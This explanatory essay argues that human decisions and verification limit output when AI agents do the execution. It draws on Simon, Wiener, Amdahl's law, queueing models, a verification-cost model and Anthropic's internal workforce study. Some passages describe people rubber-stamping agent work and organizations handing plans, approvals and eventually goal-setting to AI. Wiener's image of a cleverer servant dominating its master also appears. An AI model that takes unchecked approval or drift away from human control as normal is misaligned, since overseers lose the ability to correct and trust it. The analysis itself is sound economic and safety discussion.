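# Human decisions as the limit on output when AI does the execution

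## Execution, decisions and the claim that people become the limit

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor, without instruction at each step. In companies that rely on agents, people spend less of the day doing the work and more of it choosing work, answering the agents' questions and judging the results. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, studied its own staff in 2026, and Quiroz-Gutierrez's Fortune article *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (2026) takes its title from one employee's description of the job. An engineer in the same study complained that the agents' requests all sound equally urgent, like children who raise the same alarm over a juice box they want opened as over a bleeding finger. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, highlights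 that remark and the study's estimate of reading time. At 250 words a minute, reading one week of agent output in engineering and research, more than six million words, would take 424 hours, when a week has only 168.

Nobody reads everything the agents produce, but someone has to choose which parts to look at. Meanwhile, the agents spend more of a session waiting for a person than working.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, agents at the company worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. The agents write code and review one another's output, and for staff outside engineering they watch mail and calendars, draw up to-do lists and write briefings for meetings. Anthropic sells these agents and adopted them early, so its staff are an extreme case. A person working with this many agents gives fewer commands and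 supervises more. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats this as a problem of rationing attention, because one supervisor cannot follow everything a fleet of agents does and has to choose which ones to check.

### Execution and the four kinds of decision

Execution here means carrying out work after someone has decided on the goal, the criteria for success and the plan. A fourth kind of decision is whether to approve the steps an agent proposes during the work and its final results.

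For example, a small company that sells invoicing software might be considering a version for dentists. Its owners first have to choose the goal, which could be to launch this product, repair the one they have or sell to vets instead. Then they need criteria for success, such as 500 paying practices within a year, no more than one faulty invoice in a thousand, and no patient data on foreign servers. Next they need a plan, which here is to start in one region, reuse the old code, charge by the number of dentists in a practice and launch before the spring trade fair.

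After that, execution can begin. Agents write the software, test it, draft the contracts and help pages, and make the advertisements. As they work, they request approval for actions such as emailing 8,000 dental practices or copying live customer records into the new system. When the agents report that the product is ready, somebody has to check whether it is what the owners wanted. This check, called verification, is part of approval.

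Approving an agent's actions involves more than granting permission. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that users pursue their own goal while also giving the agent permissions, checking its accuracy, judging whether its steps are safe and trying to foresee their possible consequences. To do this well, users must track a plan with many steps and what the agent has already done, while the agent produces material faster than anyone can meaningfully review it.

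People and agents currently divide the work roughly as these definitions do. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent between October 2025 and April 2026, found that in a typical session people made most of the decisions about what to do and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Execution therefore includes many small choices, and the line between them and the plan is blurry. If an agent picks a format for storing dates, no owner will care. If it decides to round the tax on every line of an invoice, it could break the rule about one faulty invoice in a thousand, even though the choice seems similar. A choice belongs to execution only if it leaves the goal, the criteria and the plan as people set them, and sometimes nobody can tell until later whether it did.

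The four kinds of decision also affect one another. For example, if owners never say how many faulty invoices they will tolerate, they will have to argue about it once the product is finished, with no standard to judge it by. Duke CE's *Where does value come from in the age of cheap execution?*, a business-school article, sets a strict rule that a project is not ready if nobody can state the acceptance criteria, because nobody will be able to check it.

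### Attention and decision bandwidth

The idea that people's attention limits what an organization can do is much older than AI agents. The economist Herbert Simon set it out in a 1971 lecture, which Conversable Economist's *Economics of information overload* (2015) quotes at length. Simon compared information to rabbits and attention to the lettuce they eat, so more information leaves less attention. He argued that most of the cost of information therefore falls on the reader. When he told friends to work out what the New York Times cost them with their reading time included, the answer usually alarmed them.

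Simon's second example is closer to the case of the engineer with too many agents. In busy times, a foreign office's teletype machines fell behind with incoming dispatches, so the office replaced them with much faster line printers. Apparently no one asked whether the people who read the dispatches, including the foreign minister, could handle the extra volume (Caulfield, 2018, *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971*). Simon's remedy was a design rule, given in full in *Information and Attention*. A new computer or department reduces the load on everyone else only if it absorbs more information than it produces, or "listens and thinks more than it speaks". An agent that reads forty documents and returns a paragraph meets this rule, but one that answers a one-line request with forty pages does not, even if the pages are good.

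The political scientist Karl Deutsch, who spoke on the same panel, thought attention involved more than Simon had described. In Caulfield's summary, Deutsch divided it into steps: noticing that something deserves a look, keeping track of it, interpreting it, deciding on a response, carrying the response out, and learning from the result whether it was the right one. Reading covers perhaps the first half of that list. The 424 hours are therefore a poor measure of the engineer's problem. They include a lot of agent output that no one needs to read, and they leave out the work of deciding what to do about a proposal after reading it.

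A better measure is decision bandwidth, the number of decisions of a given quality that a person or an organization can make in a given time. The words "of a given quality" are important. Suppose one person directs six agents, and each returns a result every twenty minutes, for a total of eighteen results an hour. If the person needs ten minutes to judge a result properly, they can judge six an hour. The other twelve join the queue, and 96 are waiting at the end of an eight-hour day. The person could keep up by spending three minutes and twenty seconds on each result. They would then approve three times as many results, but their decision bandwidth would be the same because the decisions would be worse.

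A more intelligent person may well judge each result faster, but they still take the results more or less one at a time. In a review of experiments, Pashler (1994) found that people almost always slow down when they try to do two tasks at about the same moment that each require a fast response, and made a fairly strong case that a "central bottleneck" in the mind is part of the reason. Approving a launch plan is very different from these laboratory tasks, so this is only indirect support, but it fits the everyday experience that nobody can weigh two contracts at once. A company can start a hundred agents as easily as ten, but it can't multiply a person's attention in the same way ("attention does not fork", in the words of the Duke CE article).

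Working hours don't measure it either. In Atomic Object's *With AI Agents, Attention is the New Bottleneck*, a developer describes afternoons spent steering several agents. They were among the developer's most productive, but more tiring than a full day of writing every line by hand. The developer wasn't working longer hours, but the agents had taken over the easy tickets and routine code that used to provide some rest, leaving one judgment after another. The developer adds that trivial decisions use up the same attention as important ones, so approving a harmless command for the tenth time leaves a little less for decisions about architecture. This is one person's account on a consultancy's blog, but it gives a reason to expect that the eighth hour of deciding yields fewer good decisions than the first.

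Organizations can do better than individuals because they can divide decisions among their members. Garicano and Prat (2011), in *Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs*, survey work by economists who explain organizations as responses to the mental effort required of their members. Jonaityte and Warglien, in *Attention and Organizations*, trace the view that directing managers' attention is a key function of an organization back to Simon's work of 1947. Still, a second manager doubles the number of decisions only if the two can decide separately. Whoever sets the price for dentists needs to know what the person in charge of the plan has just changed, and finding out takes some of the time that the second manager was meant to add.

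The published concept closest to decision bandwidth is "human verification bandwidth", from *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (artificial general intelligence) by Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026). It means people's scarce capacity to validate outcomes, audit what agents did and take responsibility for it. Decision bandwidth is broader because it also includes choosing goals, criteria and plans.

### Machines that act before people can correct them

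Timing can be a problem as well as volume, because a person with only one decision to make may still make it too late. Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who wrote *Cybernetics*, raised this worry in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He granted that people can in principle criticize anything a machine does, but replied that the criticism may arrive long after it could matter. By the time a driver reacts and brakes, the car may already have hit the wall. Wiener also saw that this can happen even if the machine is no cleverer than its owner, as long as it is faster at the limited range of things it does.

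The slowness that troubled Wiener comes partly from people acting slowly and partly from their getting information late. He compared the owner of a fast machine to a patient with ataxia, who has healthy muscles but cannot stand because he gets no feedback from them about where his limbs are. Similarly, an owner may have a working off switch but not know that it is time to use it. In Wiener's example, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity goes bankrupt with a mountain of unsalable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

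The factory owner learned the facts too late, and the criterion was bad from the start because it didn't capture what the owner wanted, which was bottles that people would buy. Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, because it acts too fast and too irrevocably, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. When approval comes too late to help, the result depends entirely on the choice of goal and criteria. Measuring decisions per hour would not reveal this problem, because the owner had plenty of decision bandwidth but didn't get the information in time.

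### The argument in five steps

Simon's scarcity and Wiener's difference in speed both feed into an argument about where organizations are heading. It runs as follows.

1. Execution gets cheap. As agents improve, the time and money needed to carry out a settled piece of work fall towards the cost of the computing.
2. Deciding stays slow. People choose goals, set criteria, choose plans and approve work at roughly the pace they always have, and adding agents does not add attention.
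3. Decisions pile up. Agents deliver results, questions and new possibilities faster than people can deal with them, so finished work waits and agents stand idle.
4. Organizations approve without examining, or they delegate. Waiting is expensive, above all when competitors don't wait. People therefore wave work through, or they let AI choose the plan and do the approving.
5. In the end organizations delegate the choice of goals too. Once AI makes the plans and judges the results, people know too little to choose goals well, and organizations that leave the choice to AI outrun those that keep it. People may still sign things, but they no longer decide what the work is for.

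Catalini and colleagues argue for something close to the first four steps. In their model, the cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow, while human time and the delay before results come in limit how far the cost of verifying it can fall. The gap between what agents can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens. Firms still face competitive pressure to deploy agents when checking is hard, so it becomes rational for them to use unverified work, and others bear part of the risk. Catalini and colleagues think societies can avoid the worst of this by expanding verification alongside the agents. Mitchell and colleagues describe the fourth step in an individual user, who clicks through so many permission requests that they stop paying attention to what they approve. The fifth step belongs to a wider body of work on gradual disempowerment,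 the slow loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture without a sudden takeover.

Wiener had already sketched such an ending in a 1960 article. People want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, Wiener observed, but the two do not go together. Wiener imagined a clever Greek philosopher who was the slave of a less intelligent Roman, and supposed that such a slave must often have dominated the master's actions rather than obeyed the master's wishes.

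## How far slow decisions hold back fast execution

Agents that work ten times as fast as people don't make an organization ten times as productive if a person still has to decide what the agents do. How much productivity rises depends on a few quantities, and much of the answer follows from simple arithmetic.

### Three calculations

Take a project that needs 100 hours, 20 for deciding and 80 for execution. If agents speed up the execution tenfold, it takes 8 hours. The deciding still takes 20, so the project finishes in 28 hours, 3.6 times faster than before. Even if execution took no time at all, the 20 hours of deciding would remain, so the project can never run more than 5 times faster. This is Amdahl's law. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made the same point in 1967 about computers with many processors. If deciding takes a share d of the original time and execution becomes s times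 faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / (d + (1 − d) / s)

and the ceiling is 1/d.

Once agents are fast, speeding them up further achieves little. Making them another ten times faster would save 7.2 hours. Halving decision time would save 10 hours, more than even instant execution would save.

The law holds only if deciding and execution take turns and the hours spent deciding stay the same. Faster agents may produce more to judge. If deciding grew from 20 hours to 30, the project would take 38 hours and the gain would shrink to 2.6 times. On the other hand, a manager can decide about one project while agents execute another. Deciding time then limits the number of projects, and at 20 hours of deciding each, one manager can handle five projects in 100 hours of work. A manager who already had five human teams working in parallel was at that limit before any agents arrived.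 Agents would deliver the results sooner and more cheaply, but they would not increase the number of projects the manager could handle.

Amdahl's law leaves out waiting, which can cost more than the deciding itself. Suppose a reviewer can settle ten requests an hour. If five arrive each hour, a request takes 12 minutes on average from arrival to answer, including about 6 minutes for the review. At nine arrivals an hour it takes an hour, and at 9.9 it takes ten hours. The formula is

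average time = 1 / (requests the reviewer can settle per hour − requests that arrive per hour).

It describes the simplest single-server queue. Requests arrive independently and at random, at a steady average rate. Review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. One reviewer takes the requests in order, and none are withdrawn. The results are long-run averages. At 9.9 arrivals an hour, the queue would need months of working days to build up to its average of 99 requests.

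Requests wait an hour on average, even though the reviewer has time to spare, because they come in bunches and the reviewer can't save up quiet minutes to use later. At nine arrivals an hour, only a tenth of the reviewer's time is free for clearing a backlog. If every review took exactly six minutes instead of varying in length, the average wait would fall to 33 minutes. Agents may well make the bunching worse, since those that start work together could easily come back with questions at about the same time. But an agent that stops until it gets an answer can't send another request, which limits the queue. Six such agents never have more than six requests waiting, though they sit idle in the meantime.

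If the agents send 60 requests an hour, the formula no longer applies, because the queue never stops growing. To keep up, the reviewer has to settle each request in one minute instead of six. How much harm this does depends on how the reviewer used the six minutes. If five of them went to looking for the right file, better software could save that time without making the decision worse. But if the reviewer spent them working out how 8,000 dental practices would react to an email, the one-minute approval is a much worse decision.

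### When checking costs more than doing

These calculations treat all requests alike, but some work is far harder to check. In February 2026, Catalini and colleagues published a model built around this difference. They compare the cost of automating each task with the cost of verifying it.

The cost to automate is the complexity of the task divided by the product of computing power and accumulated knowledge. The cost to verify is

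checker's wage × feedback delay / checker's experience.

The feedback delay is the time it takes to find out whether a result was right. It ranges from milliseconds for a program that won't compile to years for a venture capital investment. Catalini and colleagues multiply the checker's wage by this delay when they calculate the cost of checking. Whoever approves an investment doesn't spend years examining it, but they remain answerable for it until the outcome is known, and the cost includes the price of bearing that risk. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can often foresee the outcome. But experts also charge more, and if their wages rise faster than their experience, hiring a more experienced checker raises the cost.

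Firms automate a task when an agent costs less than a person's wage. They can afford to verify it when checking costs less than they are willing to spend on it. Here is how an imaginary firm's 100 tasks might divide:

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Agents cheaper than people | 40 | 40 |
| People cheaper than agents | 10 | 10 |

Agents can do 80 percent of tasks more cheaply than people, and people can afford to check 50 percent. The verifiable share is the 40 percent of tasks that meet both conditions. The measurability gap is the difference between the first two figures, or 30 percentage points. The gap understates the problem, because the tasks that agents could do but nobody can afford to check make up 40 percent of the total. It is smaller because it also subtracts the 10 percent of tasks that people can check but agents don't do. Catalini and colleagues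 acknowledge this, but use the gap as a rough gauge because it equals the share that nobody can afford to check once agents can do every task.

In the model, the gap widens as computing power grows, and firms that automate junior work widen it further because they stop training the people who would later do the checking. These results are theoretical. The two cost formulas are assumptions, and the model contains no measurements of how fast either cost is changing.

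The model also explains why a firm might knowingly use work that it hasn't checked. Suppose a software firm's agent prepares yearly tax summaries for dental practices. Checking one costs the firm $20. Without a check, one summary in a hundred contains an error that costs the practice $5,000, and the firm refunds $500 of this. Skipping the check saves the firm $20 per summary and costs it an average of $5 in refunds. But the average harm is $50 per summary, and the practices bear $45 of it. If the firm had to pay for all the harm, it would check every summary.

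Catalini and colleagues use the term "priced liability" for the share of the harm that a firm has to pay for. As that share approaches zero, so does the firm's reason to spend money on checking. They give two other reasons why firms check too little. Other firms share the benefit of one firm's checking, because they can copy its tools and learn from its mistakes. And if buyers can't tell whether work has been checked, a firm can't charge more for checking it. They therefore recommend strict liability and compulsory insurance, which would make firms pay for more of the harm.

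### Does fixed human capacity cap output?

Catalini and colleagues go further than their equations support when they write that the economic value of agents' work "remains strictly capped by society's verification bandwidth".

They divide labor into two inputs. One is human steering and verification, which depends on people's time and experience. The other is measurable work, done either by people or by agents whose work can be verified. They combine the two with a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics:

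effective labor = (human steering and verification)^(1 − a) × (measurable work)^a

where a is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a is 0.8, to match the 80 hours of execution in the project above. If the human input stays fixed and measurable work grows tenfold, effective labor grows 6.3 times. Another tenfold increase multiplies it by 6.3 again, and this never stops. Fixed human capacity slows growth in this model, but it doesn't cap it.

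The result would be different if the two inputs were worse at replacing each other. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, which is 1 in a Cobb-Douglas function and 0 when the inputs only work in fixed proportions, such as one pilot per plane. Whenever it is below 1, holding one input fixed limits how far output can grow. Amdahl's law is the case where it is one half. The table shows how much output grows when execution multiplies and deciding stays fixed, with weights of 80 and 20 percent in the upper two rows.

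| Growth in execution | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobb-Douglas (elasticity 1) | 6.3 | 39.8 | 251 |
| Amdahl's law (elasticity ½) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 4.98 |
| Fixed proportions (elasticity 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Catalini and colleagues say they chose the Cobb-Douglas form because it is easy to work with, and that other forms would allow different degrees of substitution. Yet when they explain why verification matters, they rely on work by the economists Jones and Tonetti, in which production is a chain held back by its weakest links. They argue that even if AI automated 99 percent of execution, the last 1 percent of essential human oversight would hold everything back. That may be true, but this argument describes the lower rows of the table, while their equation belongs in the top row.

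A small change to the model would cap verified work. If every piece of agent work needed its own six minutes of human attention, people could verify at most ten pieces per hour of human time. Catalini and colleagues do say that deploying more agents than people can supervise lowers the share of work that gets verified. In their equations, though, the verifiable share depends on the cost of checking a task and not on how many times agents perform it, so a firm that can afford to check one invoice can apparently afford to check any number of them.

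The model does contain another kind of limit, because harm from unverified work grows in proportion to the number of agents while output grows more slowly. Past some point, each additional agent does more harm than good. This limit comes from using agents where nobody can check their work, so firms that used them only for verifiable tasks would never reach it.

The most realistic row of the table depends on whether extra execution can make up for scarce judgment. Sometimes it can. Instead of arguing for a month about how to charge dentists, the owners of the invoicing company could have agents build three versions and see which one sells. But ten drafts of a contract don't help if the delay is in choosing one and signing it. Decisions therefore probably set a nearly hard limit on a single project with required approvals, and a looser one on a whole economy, where firms can move towards work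 that needs fewer decisions.

### Does judgment gain value as AI improves?

Other economists think the same scarcity is good for people. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, model a worker who keeps improving a piece of work until they can't find another improvement. They call the ability to spot the next improvement "opportunity judgment". A worker with a 50 percent chance of spotting one each time makes one improvement on average before stopping, and a worker with a 90 percent chance makes nine. A tool that raises the net value of each improvement from $100 to $200 is therefore worth an average of $100 to the first worker and $900 to the second. In this model, better tools always make opportunity judgment more valuable.

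Agrawal and colleagues distinguish this from payoff judgment, which is knowing what to do once the facts are clear, as when a doctor has a diagnosis and must choose a treatment. Better tools usually make payoff judgment more valuable too, but people put in less effort when they have a good tool, and if effort falls far enough, the benefit disappears. Agrawal makes the general point in the Technology Policy Institute's *The Economics of AI* that people combine predictions with judgment to make decisions, so human judgment becomes more valuable as AI makes prediction cheaper. The 2025 model even implies that full automation may become less likely as tools improve, because someone has to set the judgment in advance to automate a process completely, and that loses more when judgment is worth more.

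All of this is consistent with human judgment being a bottleneck. In the Cobb-Douglas function, too, an hour of judgment becomes more valuable as agents' work becomes plentiful. People with good judgment can charge more for it, and everyone else waits longer for their attention. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* reports that in January 2026 Anthropic found the largest productivity gains on complex work, which also needs the most human oversight. The need for people can easily be both a bottleneck and a "force multiplier", which Axios presents as alternatives.

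People also don't automatically make better judgments when they use AI. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which radiologists used an AI tool that was better than two-thirds of them, yet on average their performance did not improve. The doctors didn't know when to trust the tool and often overruled it when it was confident. The value that judgment gains in the model therefore depends on people knowing when to rely on their own judgment.

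Researchers disagree about whether human judgment will stay scarce. In an interview, *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (Euchner and Agrawal, 2025), Agrawal argues that only people can weigh values, preferences and trade-offs. Catalini and colleagues argue that agents are acquiring judgment too. Agents can already find opportunities by searching through combinations of known ideas, and Catalini and colleagues expect them to learn which action suits which situation by simulating the results. They also expect the human advantage in flexibility, which Agrawal and colleagues treat as lasting, to shrink as more of people's experience becomes data. They argue that checking will stay scarce for longer, partly because one person can't check the work of a hundred agents at once.

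In Justified Posteriors' *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines*, Goldfarb concedes that with enough data, AI can in principle learn to predict judgment, and that people then "move up the stack" to broader decisions. He thinks there are limits, because the data may never be sufficient, people's tastes change, and they leave much of what they want from a goal unsaid. He also thinks AI is a long way from handling office politics. But he admits that in 2018 he didn't foresee how quickly AI would learn language and coding, so his sense of what is far off deserves some caution.

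Catalini and colleagues' position also has a weakness, because it isn't obvious why agents that can learn judgment from data can't learn to verify. Part of the answer is that AI checkers may share the blind spots of the agents they check. The rest comes from how Catalini and colleagues define verification. Once a check becomes measurable, such as a software test that a program passes or fails, they count it as execution. Human verification is then, by definition, whatever machines can't yet measure, and the definition doesn't show how much of that will be left in ten years.

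Goldfarb has a better argument for a lasting human role. If machines exist to serve people, they depend on people for information about what people want. This is a reason for people to keep choosing goals, but it doesn't require them to approve steps or check results. An AI with enough information about its owners' preferences might need very little further input from them.

### How slow is human thought?

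The claim that deciding will stay slow often rests on biology. A well-known estimate, from Zheng and Meister's *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), is that human behavior runs at about 10 bits a second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A very fast typist hits ten keys a second, but English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. In another example, a speedcuber studied a Rubik's cube for 5.5 seconds and then solved it blindfolded. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so the speedcuber took in about 65 bits, or about 12 a second. By comparison, the senses collect roughly a billion bits a second.

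The figure of 10 bits a second is approximate. The rates in Zheng and Meister's table range from about 5 bits a second for memorizing binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognizing objects. In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) measured the capacity to select and prioritize information and found only 3 to 4 bits a second. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called Zheng and Meister's estimate "airtight" for conscious tasks but noted that unconscious processes such as walking could have much higher rates, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025).

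Even if the estimate is right, we can infer little from it about how many decisions a person can make. Approving or rejecting a request takes at most one bit. At 10 bits a second, a reviewer could settle 36,000 requests an hour, but the reviewer in the queue above settles ten. That reviewer spends nearly all the time reading, remembering and imagining what might go wrong. Nobody knows how many bits it takes to judge a launch plan. Zheng and Meister's method couldn't measure it, because the method needs a task with a clear criterion for a correct solution, and choosing a goal has no such criterion.

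A low rate of choices can also direct a great deal of work. Jiang (*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, 2026) points out that the figure of 10 bits a second measures how fast people update their high-level choices and leaves out most of the work of carrying them out. Someone solving a Rubik's cube decides a few times a second which face to turn, and their trained hands make the turns. Likewise, a short sentence can convey a lot to a listener who shares the speaker's background. The same should hold for AI agents. If an agent already knows the business, ten words from a manager can start a week of useful work, and the manager's 10 bits a second then hold the work back little.

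The mental bottleneck that Pashler argued for is better evidence that deciding will stay slow. Zheng and Meister add that even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time, although a player who could examine them all at once would have a huge advantage. Meister told Scientific American that if people could have a thousand thoughts in parallel, each at 10 bits a second, the gap between the speed of thought and the speed of the senses would be much smaller. He said that almost nothing is known about why they can't.

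A brain implant might not help much. Elon Musk has said that his company Neuralink should give people a faster connection to computers because typing with their fingers is too slow. Zheng and Meister predict that even with an implant, Musk's brain would still communicate at about 10 bits a second, and that he could use a telephone instead. Jiang is more hopeful about modest gains and leaves open whether people have a faster inner stream of plans that current tests miss. But Jiang also points out that an implant might detect a word that someone considers and then decides not to say. The word becomes that person's statement only when they confirm it, so at some point the speed of confirming matters more than the speed of reading the brain. Likewise, a machine that predicts a manager will approve something does not yet have the manager's approval.

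### Which limits better AI could lift

Biology, law, trust and coordination all slow decisions, and better AI would affect each of them differently.

AI can't make a person think faster, but it can reduce how much they have to think about. It can find the relevant page, explain an unfamiliar term or turn a vague request into a clear choice between two options. But it may also leave out or bury what matters. Duke CE describes a negotiation that depended on two seemingly minor parameters. The AI's meeting notes recorded both halfway down a list, while someone taking notes on paper had circled them in red. AI that could reliably pick out such details would save readers a lot of time, but until then they have to read the whole list.

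Legal limits don't depend directly on what AI can do. Goldfarb said on Justified Posteriors that self-driving cars are better than human drivers, but that he still drove himself to work that day, partly because Canadian law requires it. Legislators might eventually change the law if the cars improve, but they work at their own pace and may want to keep a person responsible for reasons unrelated to how well the car drives.

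Trust responds much more to better AI, because people check less when they have seen a system succeed many times. How quickly they gain this confidence depends on the feedback delay. The owners of the invoicing company wanted no more than one faulty invoice in a thousand. If they check 3,000 invoices chosen at random and find no faults, they can be about 95 percent confident that the fault rate is below that level. Agents could produce those invoices in an afternoon. But if the owners want to know whether dentists will renew their subscriptions after a year, they have to wait a year. Running more agents doesn't shorten the wait, although a good forecast might make the owners willing to act sooner.

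Coordination takes time because several people have to agree, or at least not obstruct. Goldfarb describes someone who runs AI at a large healthcare organization, hears from 20 or more vendors every week, and picks one or two. To choose, he has to know which decisions his colleagues insist on making themselves, who has the power to resist a change, and who would just be unhappy about it. One of the interviewers said this sounded like a good job for an AI, and Goldfarb conceded that it might be in principle. AI can already draft a compromise or tell everyone what has changed since the last meeting, but it can't make people want the same thing. If people let their agents negotiate for them, they hand over part of the decision.

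These differences affect the ceiling in Amdahl's law. Suppose the 20 hours of deciding consist of 6 hours of reading and thinking, 2 hours of approvals required by law, 6 hours of rechecking work that people don't fully trust, and 6 hours of meetings. Better AI might cut reading and thinking to 3 hours, rechecking to 1 and meetings to 4, but the approvals would still take 2 hours unless the law changed. Deciding would then take 10 hours. With execution at 8 hours, the project would finish in 18 hours, 5.6 times faster than the original 100 and beyond the old ceiling of 5. The new ceiling would be 10.

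## What firms that rely on agents report

The most detailed figures on how slow decisions affect a real company come from Anthropic. In October 2026, its researchers Nathan Wilmers, Regina Catipon, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory published the workforce study that includes the estimate of 424 hours of reading a week. They concluded that human attention had become the bottleneck for what agents produce. They may well be right, but the time that agents spend waiting for people, their most striking figure, is weak evidence for that conclusion.

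### Anthropic's study of its own workforce

Wilmers and colleagues had far more access than an outside researcher would. They used employment records, AI usage logs, output measures, staff surveys, internal messages, calendars and interviewers' scorecards for job candidates. They also interviewed 17 employees at length, according to *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, an article from 腾讯科技, the technology news service of the Chinese company Tencent.

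Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) explains how Wilmers and colleagues arrived at their figure of six agent hours for every employee hour. The researchers added up how long agents ran in interactive sessions, which an employee directs, and left out any wait longer than 30 minutes. They compared the total with the number of employees times 40 hours a week. If employees work 60 hours a week instead, the ratio falls from six to four. If the total includes waits shorter than 30 minutes, agents spent some of the counted hours waiting.

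Three agents that each work for an hour side by side count as three hours. Six times the hours therefore doesn't mean six times the output, as the Chinese technology site 爱范儿 points out in *看完Anthropic内部工作报告，真替应届生捏把汗* (2026). But the ratio leaves out agents that run without an employee directing them. In the research departments, the ratio was 19 to 1, according to Dominguez (2026) in the newsletter article *The Agent Workforce Kit*.

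Output per person also rose, but by very different amounts. Dominguez reports that engineers made 5.1 times as many commits (saved batches of code changes) as in December 2025. Data scientists ran 3.1 times as many queries, and legal staff processed 3.1 times as many contracts. Salespeople closed 1.7 times as many deals, and recruiters made 1.4 times as many hires. The gains were smallest in sales and recruiting, the two jobs where a customer or candidate has to decide, which is roughly what Amdahl's law would predict. But the comparison is loose, because a commit can be any size and Anthropic's revenue was growing rapidly at the time, so salespeople would probably have closed more deals anyway.

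To separate the effect of agents from the company's growth, Wilmers and colleagues followed 192 engineers who adopted coding agents and 74 who had not yet adopted them. They compared each engineer's output with that engineer's earlier output and subtracted changes that affected everyone in a given month. Commits rose quickly after adoption. The researchers also compared agent-written and hand-written code by the same employee in the same month and directory. Tencent Technology (腾讯科技) reports that they found no statistically significant difference in how much of each kind engineers deleted or reversed within 90 days.

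This method accounts for lasting differences between engineers, such as some being more productive than others, but not for when they adopt an agent. An engineer who is about to write a lot of new code has good reason to adopt an agent that month, and would have made more commits anyway. The researchers acknowledge that "tool adoption is not random" and that more code isn't necessarily better code. Their quality test also relies on engineers noticing faults and deleting the code. If engineers are too busy to look closely at what agents write, bad code may survive for 90 days as easily as good code.

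Employees have responded to this output by building tools to manage it, work that Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work". They write specifications for runs with several agents, have agents review other agents, and build monitors. One engineer has an AI assistant screen the requests that other agents send, and another gave a team of agents a performance review. Meta-work grew from 10 percent of interactive sessions in fall 2025 to 22 percent in spring 2026. Hochstein notes that the share was highest among infrastructure staff, at 29 percent. According to Dominguez, the employees' standing instructions for agents grew from a few hundred to 8,500 over a year.

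Some accounts overstate the change. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026), which summarizes a Guardian article, gives the 22 percent as a share of employees' time, but it is a share of sessions, and a session can take two minutes of someone's attention or a whole afternoon. In the April 2026 staff survey, one in five answers to an open question described a shift from doing the work to managing Claudes. Token Runner points out that this is a fifth of the answers, not of the staff.

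It isn't clear whether meta-work saves more time than it takes. An hour spent on a standing instruction might spare an engineer a hundred questions, or the agents might never need it. In some cases meta-work replaces the old job entirely. Quiroz-Gutierrez describes a design team that wrote short texts for Anthropic's website, including the greetings on Claude.ai. In spring 2026 the team began using AI to write them, and its members moved on to writing prompts and tests that help set the criteria for what Claude writes.

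The median Anthropic employee also spent 20 percent more time in meetings than a year earlier, and the rise was 16 percent among technical staff who manage nobody. Anthropic attributes this to the great importance of trust and accountability between people, according to *Anthropic报告：AI重塑公司用工结构，初级技术岗招聘明显收缩* (2026), from the Chinese news site IT之家. The increase would fit the idea that people now spend their time on decisions while agents do the rest, but growth alone could easily account for it, because Anthropic tripled in size that year and so had about nine times as many pairs of people who might need to talk.

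### Does waiting mean lost output?

In interactive sessions, agents spent about 80 percent of the time waiting for a person. The same percentage can arise in very different ways, so it does not necessarily mean that much time was wasted.

Suppose an agent works for ten minutes and then needs five minutes of a person's attention before it can continue. Three such agents keep the person fully busy. Together they finish 12 rounds of work an hour, and each waits a third of the time. If the person starts seven more, the agents have to queue. Each round then takes 50 minutes, ten of work and 40 of waiting, so each agent waits 80 percent of the time. The ten agents together still finish 12 rounds an hour, so closing seven of them would not reduce output.

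Attention is the bottleneck in this example because the person has no free minutes. But someone who starts a single agent, goes to lunch and replies 40 minutes later also produces a figure of 80 percent, despite having attention to spare. Agents may also wait while people sleep, sit in meetings or do more important work. The count of agent hours excludes waits of more than 30 minutes. If the 80 percent figure includes them, it is much weaker evidence that attention is the bottleneck.

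An agent waiting for an answer also costs little because it uses very little computing, whereas a company pays its employees while they wait. Hochstein observes that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Idle agents don't necessarily show a shortage of people to direct them, just as an idle office printer doesn't show a shortage of people to use it. At Anthropic, where one employee described "eternal pressure" to move fast and use Claude for everything, people may well start more sessions than they need.

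The reading estimates say more about the limits of attention. Hochstein gives these figures for one person's agents, on the assumption that a token (the unit of text a model produces) is three quarters of a word:

| Department | Hours to read a week of output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
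| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

With ten hours a week for reading, someone in marketing could get through 83 percent of what their agents write, and an engineer 2.4 percent. Engineers therefore have to be very selective, but the figures don't measure whether they miss anything important. Tests can check much of the code, other agents review it, and notes on abandoned attempts rarely matter.

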